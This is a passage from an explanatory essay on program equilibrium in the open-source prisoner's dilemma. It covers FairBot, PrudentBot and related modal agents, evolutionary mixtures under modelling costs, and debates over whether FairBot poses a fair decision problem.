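CooperateBots can drift into a population of FairBots because they do equally well. If programs also lose points for working out what their opponents will do, CooperateBots do better than FairBots, because they don't work anything out. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant analysed this version of the game with the same payoffs as here, deducting a small number of points, ε, for every level of modelling in a program's code. A level corresponds roughly to one box inside another. (This ε is different from the probability in the ε-grounded FairBot.) The deduction is zero for CooperateBot and DefectBot, ε for FairBot and 2ε for PrudentBot.

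Two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium, however small the cost. The best replies among the four programs, for small ε, are now:

- DefectBot against CooperateBot, for 3 points.
- DefectBot against DefectBot, for 1 point.
- CooperateBot against FairBot, for 2 points, compared with 2 − ε for FairBot.
- FairBot against PrudentBot, for 2 − ε points, compared with 2 − 2ε for PrudentBot.

Only DefectBot is the best reply to itself. Garrabrant believed that two DefectBots were the only equilibrium in which each player submits a single modal agent, though he hadn't proved it.

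But the players can also choose their programs at random. Suppose each player submits CooperateBot with probability c, FairBot with probability f and PrudentBot with probability p. This is an equilibrium only if all three programs have the same expected payoff, since otherwise a player would do better by dropping the worst one.

1. CooperateBot gets 2 from CooperateBot and FairBot but 0 from PrudentBot, so it expects 2c + 2f = 2 − 2p.
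2. FairBot gets 2 from all three and pays ε, so it expects 2 − ε. CooperateBot does equally well if p = ε/2.
3. PrudentBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 2 from the others, and pays 2ε, so it expects 2 + c − 2ε. FairBot does equally well if c = ε.
4. The remaining probability goes to FairBot, so f = 1 − 3ε/2.

DefectBot would get 3 from CooperateBot and 1 from the others, for an average of 1 + 2ε, so it can't do better than the rest if ε is at most 1/3. With a cost of ε = 0.1 per level, the mixture is 85% FairBot, 10% CooperateBot and 5% PrudentBot.

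| Program | Payoff before costs | Cost | Payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| FairBot | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| PrudentBot | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| DefectBot, if someone submits it | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

A reader of Garrabrant's analysis found a second mixture, which also includes DefectBots, for costs between 1/4 and 1/3. At a cost of exactly 1/3, its share of DefectBots falls to zero, leaving 1/3 CooperateBots, 1/2 FairBots and 1/6 PrudentBots. As a check, the formulas above give the same shares at that cost.

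Each player in the good mixture has an expected payoff of 2 − ε, exactly the net payoff each of two FairBots would get. Garrabrant had assumed that only mutual defection would survive, and the better result surprised him. CooperateBots keep more of their payoff by leaving others to punish defectors. FairBots give up some payoff to punish defectors, but keep more by not punishing CooperateBots. PrudentBots give up payoff to punish both, and what they gain from CooperateBots makes up for the extra loss.

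For costs below 1/4, there are two other equilibria among these four programs, and both give each player a payoff of 1. In one, everyone submits DefectBot. In the other, each player submits FairBot with probability ε and DefectBot otherwise.

The good mixture remains an equilibrium even if players can submit any modal agent. To beat it when ε is small, a program would have to exploit CooperateBot, cooperate with FairBot and pay for at most one level of modelling. The chain of worlds shows why this is impossible:

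1. Suppose a program with one level of modelling reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot. FairBot must have proved that it cooperates, so it cooperates at every world, including world 1.
2. At world 0, FairBot cooperates with everyone, just as CooperateBot does. At world 1, a program can only look at world 0, so it treats the two opponents alike and cooperates with CooperateBot too.
3. CooperateBot makes the same move at every world. A program with one level of modelling therefore learns nothing new about it at higher worlds, and goes on cooperating with it.

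### Who ends up in the population?

Garrabrant also simulated populations of the four programs. A population of only DefectBots is now stable against small invasions. FairBots with a population share of f average 1 + f − ε among DefectBots, so they do better only if f is greater than the penalty ε. If ε is 0.1, they spread only once they make up more than a tenth of the population. The 2013 critic's conclusion is therefore right for this version of the game, though for a different reason.

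The good mixture is unstable, and in the simulations small disturbances slowly grew. But the population didn't collapse into defection. For small costs and nearly all starting populations that included all four programs, it went round in a long cycle:

1. For most of the time, nearly every program is a FairBot.
2. CooperateBots slowly spread because they avoid the cost of modelling.
3. PrudentBots then multiply by exploiting them.
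4. Once CooperateBots are rare again, FairBots replace PrudentBots because they are cheaper.

The payoffs explain why PrudentBots arrive before DefectBots. PrudentBots do better than FairBots once the share of CooperateBots exceeds the cost ε. If DefectBots are rare, they do better than FairBots only once that share exceeds (1 − ε)/2. When ε is 0.1, these thresholds are 10% and 45%. PrudentBots therefore start to reduce the number of CooperateBots long before DefectBots can profit from them.

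In a second simulation, new programs joined one at a time, and each was the best reply to the programs already there. No new DefectBots joined unless the population started with very few FairBots or PrudentBots.

These results give a better reason to cooperate with FairBot than the folk theorem does. When modelling takes few resources, FairBot is by far the most common program in the good mixture, and every program in the mixture cooperates with it. A player who expects to meet this population loses nearly a point per match by defecting against FairBot.

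However, the argument depends on how we set the deduction for modelling an opponent. One reader objected that it should vary with the opponent, since it is much easier to prove that CooperateBot cooperates than that another FairBot does. The argument also depends on which programs are in the initial population. Garrabrant's simulations left out A and every CliqueBot. In a population that consisted mostly of A, a program that cooperated with FairBot and defected against A would get about 1 point before deductions, while A would get about 2.

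## Is FairBot a fairer test than other conditional opponents?

In a population of mostly FairBots, an agent should cooperate with them. But someone can write a program that rewards or punishes anything, from defecting to using long variable names, so the same agent might do badly against other programs. Its payoff against FairBot may therefore be no evidence of how rational it is.

Barasz and colleagues show that no program does best against every opponent. For any program X, there is a program Y that defects if its opponent's text is identical to X's and otherwise cooperates. X gets at most 1 against Y, but any program with a different text can get 3 by defecting. A commenter on the 2013 preprint made the reverse point that even a foolish X does better than PrudentBot against programs that cooperate only with X.

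An opponent can do much the same without looking at text. Suppose modal agents X and Y make different moves against a modal agent W. Then another modal agent can cooperate with X and defect against Y by cooperating only if a strong enough theory proves that its opponent makes the same move against W as X does.

### TrollBot and JustBot

TrollBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot:

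TrollBot(X) ↔ □X(DB).

FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against them and each gets 1. TrollBot rewards CooperateBot for the mistake of cooperating with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 2.

JustBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot:

JustBot(X) ↔ □X(FB).

The right-hand side is the same as in FairBot's own rule, so JustBot and FairBot make the same move against every opponent, but the best replies to them are different. An agent that defects against FairBot loses FairBot's cooperation, whereas JustBot still cooperates with an agent that defects against it, as long as that agent provably cooperates with FairBot. For example, a program that cooperates with FairBot's exact text and defects against everything else gets 3 from JustBot.

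Barasz and colleagues call two programs behaviourally equivalent if, for every opponent, Peano Arithmetic proves that they make the same move against it. No modal agent can treat two such programs differently.

**Theorem 4.8.** If two programs are behaviourally equivalent, PA proves that any given modal agent makes the same move against both.

The theorem holds because provably equivalent statements are interchangeable in a modal agent's rule. A modal agent therefore treats JustBot exactly as it treats FairBot, and gets at most 2 from either.

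### UnfairBot and the price of FairBot's cooperation

A commenter in the 2013 thread proposed UnfairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent defects against it:

UB(X) ↔ □¬X(UB).

The payoff argument for cooperating with FairBot also supports defecting against UnfairBot. An agent that provably does so gets 3, and any other agent gets at most 1. A good decision theory should apparently get 2 from FairBot and 3 from UnfairBot, but the commenter proved that no modal agent can get both to cooperate.

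1. X's rule combines statements that each begin with a box. If PA is inconsistent, all of these statements are true, so X makes the same move against every opponent. PA can verify this, so it proves □⊥ → (X(FB) ↔ X(UB)).
2. Suppose FairBot and UnfairBot both cooperate with X. Then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot and defects against UnfairBot.
3. By lines 1 and 2, PA proves ¬□⊥, which says that PA is consistent.
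4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA can't prove this, so at least one of the two programs defects against X.

In the chain of worlds, X makes only one move at world 0. That move has to be C for FairBot but D for UnfairBot.

The payoffs to the program at the left of each row are as follows.

| | FairBot | UnfairBot | TrollBot | JustBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
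| DefectBot | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A modal agent that wins FairBot's cooperation gains one point against FairBot but gives up at least two against UnfairBot. It therefore comes out ahead only if FairBots are more than twice as common as UnfairBots.

Another commenter thought a program called TrollDetector could be an exception to the result. It cooperates with opponents that defect against DefectBot, and defects against the rest. The reply was that TrollDetector isn't a modal agent, so the theorem doesn't cover it. But it still fails to get FairBot to cooperate. To prove that TrollDetector cooperates with FairBot, PA would have to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and hence that PA is consistent. FairBot finds no such proof and defects, and TrollDetector gets 0.

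Some programs outside the class succeed. For example, the program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text gets 2 from FairBot and 3 from UnfairBot, but it defects against any FairBot with different wording.

The agent discussed earlier, which searches for proofs in ZFC up to a fixed limit, cooperates with a FairBot that searches PA without a limit. Against UnfairBot, it finds a proof that defecting leads to a payoff of 3, because if it defects, PA can prove this from its computation. The agent also gives up nothing against program A, which cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates exactly when PA is consistent. PA can prove the move of any opponent that always returns one. If it also proved that the opponent cooperates exactly when PA is consistent, it would prove either its own consistency or its own inconsistency, and a sound PA proves neither. A therefore defects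 against every such opponent.

So modal agents, whose searches have no limit, must give something up to win FairBot's cooperation. An agent that finishes its computation need not, if its opponents can search for long enough to follow that computation.

### Behaviour, source text and third parties

One reason to prefer FairBot as a test is that it responds to what its opponent does, not to the text of the opponent's code. Theorem 4.8 makes this precise and rules out opponents that reward or punish a particular text. But the theorem applies equally to TrollBot, JustBot and UnfairBot, because they are also modal agents.

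A second reason is that FairBot responds to how the agent treats FairBot, while TrollBot and JustBot respond to how the agent treats someone else. If an agent loses a point to TrollBot by playing correctly against DefectBot, it seems unreasonable to blame the agent for the loss. The same reasoning also excuses an agent that fails to cooperate with PrudentBot, which checks how its opponents treat DefectBot. Supporters of the FairBot requirement might accept that, since the requirement doesn't cover PrudentBot.

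UnfairBot and programs A and B meet this standard as well as FairBot does, since they all have rank 0. Preferring FairBot to them requires a further reason.

### Which opponents is an agent likely to meet?

Barasz and colleagues suggest that FairBot is a fairer test than TrollBot or JustBot because an agent is more likely to meet it. An agent is bound to meet some programs that ignore it, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and others that respond to predictions of its behaviour, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. They don't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. They offer this as an informal judgement and wonder whether anyone can formalise it elegantly.

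Participants in the 2013 thread tried to do so. One argued that TrollBots would nearly vanish from almost any diverse population whose members reproduced according to their payoffs. Another proposed calling a program a troll if it can't survive in a population of its own copies, or in one that also contains CooperateBots and DefectBots.

TrollBot and UnfairBot do badly on this test. TrollBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, where DefectBot gets 3, and does no better than DefectBot against the others. UnfairBot gets 0 from DefectBot and 1 from its own copy, while DefectBot gets 1 from its own copy and 3 from UnfairBot. But JustBot gets exactly what FairBot gets against any modal agent, so nothing in a population of modal agents would remove it. It could arise by accident if a programmer revised a FairBot but left a fixed copy of the old code in the line that names the program to be tested. Program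 A also survives, since it gets 2 from its copies and 3 from CooperateBots. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer FairBot to A.

Someone in the thread also suggested judging programs by their results in an average environment, where simpler programs are more common. This weighting doesn't favour FairBot over UnfairBot, because their code differs by only one letter. FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent returns C, and UnfairBot searches for a proof that it returns D. If the two were equally common, a modal agent would do better to defect against both.

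One participant thought the question was empirical, because people consider some strategies unfair for cultural or biological reasons that look arbitrary from outside, and unfamiliar opponents might do the same. The little evidence from real tournaments supports this. In one that Filan describes on Manifold, a prediction market, many entrants searched the opponent's code for a string that would by itself mean "I will cooperate with you", and defected if they didn't find one. He doubts that this quite makes sense, but thinks such tricks can be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation. These opponents respond to text, so they fail even the first standard that FairBot meets.

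The tit-for-tat simulators described earlier are a harder case for the claim that trolls are rare. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and every higher level copies its opponent's move against the level below. Like TrollBot, each higher level therefore bases its move on how the opponent plays against a different program. Yet the simulators are a simple version of tit-for-tat, and someone could easily submit one in good faith.

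The commenters considered several ways to play against them, with these payoffs:

| Agent's rule | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate, as FairBot does | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always defect, as PrudentBot does | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defect only against level 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperate only with odd levels | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If these five levels are equally common, cooperating with all of them earns the most, 10 points in total. Defecting against level 0 gains one point but loses two against level 1, which copies the defection. In general, an agent should cooperate with a level if the next level up is more than half as common.

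The participant who was content to defect against the whole family said he would reconsider if he expected the higher levels to outnumber CooperateBots. With the payoffs used here, FairBot starts to do better than PrudentBot against the family at exactly that point. His argument that CooperateBots occur naturally is plausible for rocks and viruses, but much less plausible for programs that people submit to a tournament.

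Someone else in the thread described the general pattern with two programs. BabyBear can be any program, and MamaBear cooperates with you if and only if you cooperate with BabyBear. If BabyBear acts the same whatever you do, you lose one point by cooperating with it and gain two from each MamaBear. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if there is more than one MamaBear for every two BabyBears, and the commenter pointed out that you can only learn that ratio by observation. TrollBot is a MamaBear whose BabyBear is DefectBot, so if TrollBots were more than half as common as DefectBots, agents would do better to cooperate with DefectBot.

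FairBot is both MamaBear and BabyBear, so the ratio of MamaBears to BabyBears is always one to one. If an agent can treat its provable move as something it chooses, it loses one point and gains two by cooperating with FairBot, whatever other programs are in the population. This is a better reason to separate FairBot from TrollBot than the claim that trolls are rare, because it doesn't require a guess about the population. But it doesn't separate FairBot from UnfairBot, which also responds to how the agent treats it. Defending FairBot as the fairer test of those two requires arguing that hardly anyone would want to submit UnfairBot.

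### Does FairBot pose a fair decision problem?

Supporters of functional decision theory have a general reply to the objection that an opponent can be designed to punish any decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every setting, and claim only that theirs seems to do best in *fair* problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's predictor is fair because she responds to whether people take one box or two. She would be unfair if she scanned their brains and penalised them for following causal decision theory.

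TrollBot, JustBot and the simulators pose unfair problems, because the outcome depends on what the agent does in another match. Whether FairBot poses a fair problem depends on how we read the definition of fairness.

- On a strict reading, any two agents that make the same move must get the same outcome. FairBot fails, because it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against E, the program that cooperates if and only if PA is consistent, although both cooperate with it.
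- On a weaker reading, any two agents that *provably* make the same move must get the same outcome. FairBot passes, and so do UnfairBot and program A.

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to need something like the weaker reading. They say that how or why you take one box doesn't matter to Newcomb's predictor, "so long as you one-box predictably". Someone who takes one box for reasons the predictor can't foresee may find the box empty, just as E gets 0 from FairBot. FairBot is therefore about as fair as Newcomb's predictor. It meets even the strict reading if we consider only agents that always return a move and FairBots that search long enough to work out their moves.

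In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares point out another flaw in the strict reading. Suppose someone keeps a copy of a follower of functional decision theory and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The follower always loses, while a causal decision theorist may win. The strict reading excludes FairBot but counts this problem as fair, because the outcome depends only on the agent's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it intuitively unfair. They would rather compare the follower's result with how the causal theorist does in a similar game against a copy of the causal theorist, but they don't know of a principled way to convert problems like this in general.

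### Is the idea of fairness fitted to the theory?

The critic who argued in 2026 that functional decision theory gives no definite advice also objected to judging decision theories by how well their followers do. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, he imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes functional decision theory. A reader replied that one can invent such a world for any decision theory, which is why people call these problems unfair.

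*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post replying to the critic, explains why it is reasonable to ignore tricksters who reward agents for following a particular decision theory. It gives every problem a weight and compares the theories by their total weighted payoffs. For every trickster who pays a million dollars to followers of causal decision theory, there is a possible trickster who pays the same to followers of functional decision theory. If we have no reason to give one more weight than the other, they cancel out, and only the fair problems affect the comparison.

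This argument also gives a principled way to distinguish FairBot from TrollBot. TrollBot has a mirror image, a program that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent *defects* against DefectBot. An agent makes only one move against DefectBot, so it can't get both programs to cooperate. If the two are equally likely, their incentives cancel out, and the agent should defect against DefectBot for the extra point. FairBot and UnfairBot are also mirror images, but the agent plays them in separate matches. If its opponents can follow its computation, it can cooperate with one and defect against the other, so their incentives don't cancel out and the same agent can do well against both.

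However, two mirror-image problems cancel out only if they are equally likely, and they may not be. People might well submit PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Nobody has much reason to write a program that instead requires proof that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot.

Commenters on the post raised a deeper objection, that each decision theory can have its own idea of fairness. One argued that Newcomb's problem is unfair on a reasonable definition, because the predictor punishes people for choosing the more useful option, and usefulness is a causal notion. Another suggested that causal decision theorists could call a problem fair if the agent's decision causally affects the outcome, while evidential decision theorists could require only that the decision be evidence about the outcome.

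Yudkowsky and Soares make a very similar complaint about the argument that taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor did. In their view, each way of imagining alternative choices gives its own notion of which option is better in every case, so no such notion can decide between theories. They prefer to compare how much agents get in practice. But that comparison requires deciding which problems count, which the definition of fairness was supposed to settle. FairBot's response depends on the agent's behaviour if we include what PA can prove about that behaviour, but not if we include only what the agent can now influence.

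One defender replied that people who disagree about decisions still agree about outcomes, since nobody prefers less money. The objector asked whether the defender meant the outcome of a single decision or the outcome of having a certain decision procedure. Given this distinction, a causal decision theorist can call FairBot a fair test of which program to submit but not of which move to make.
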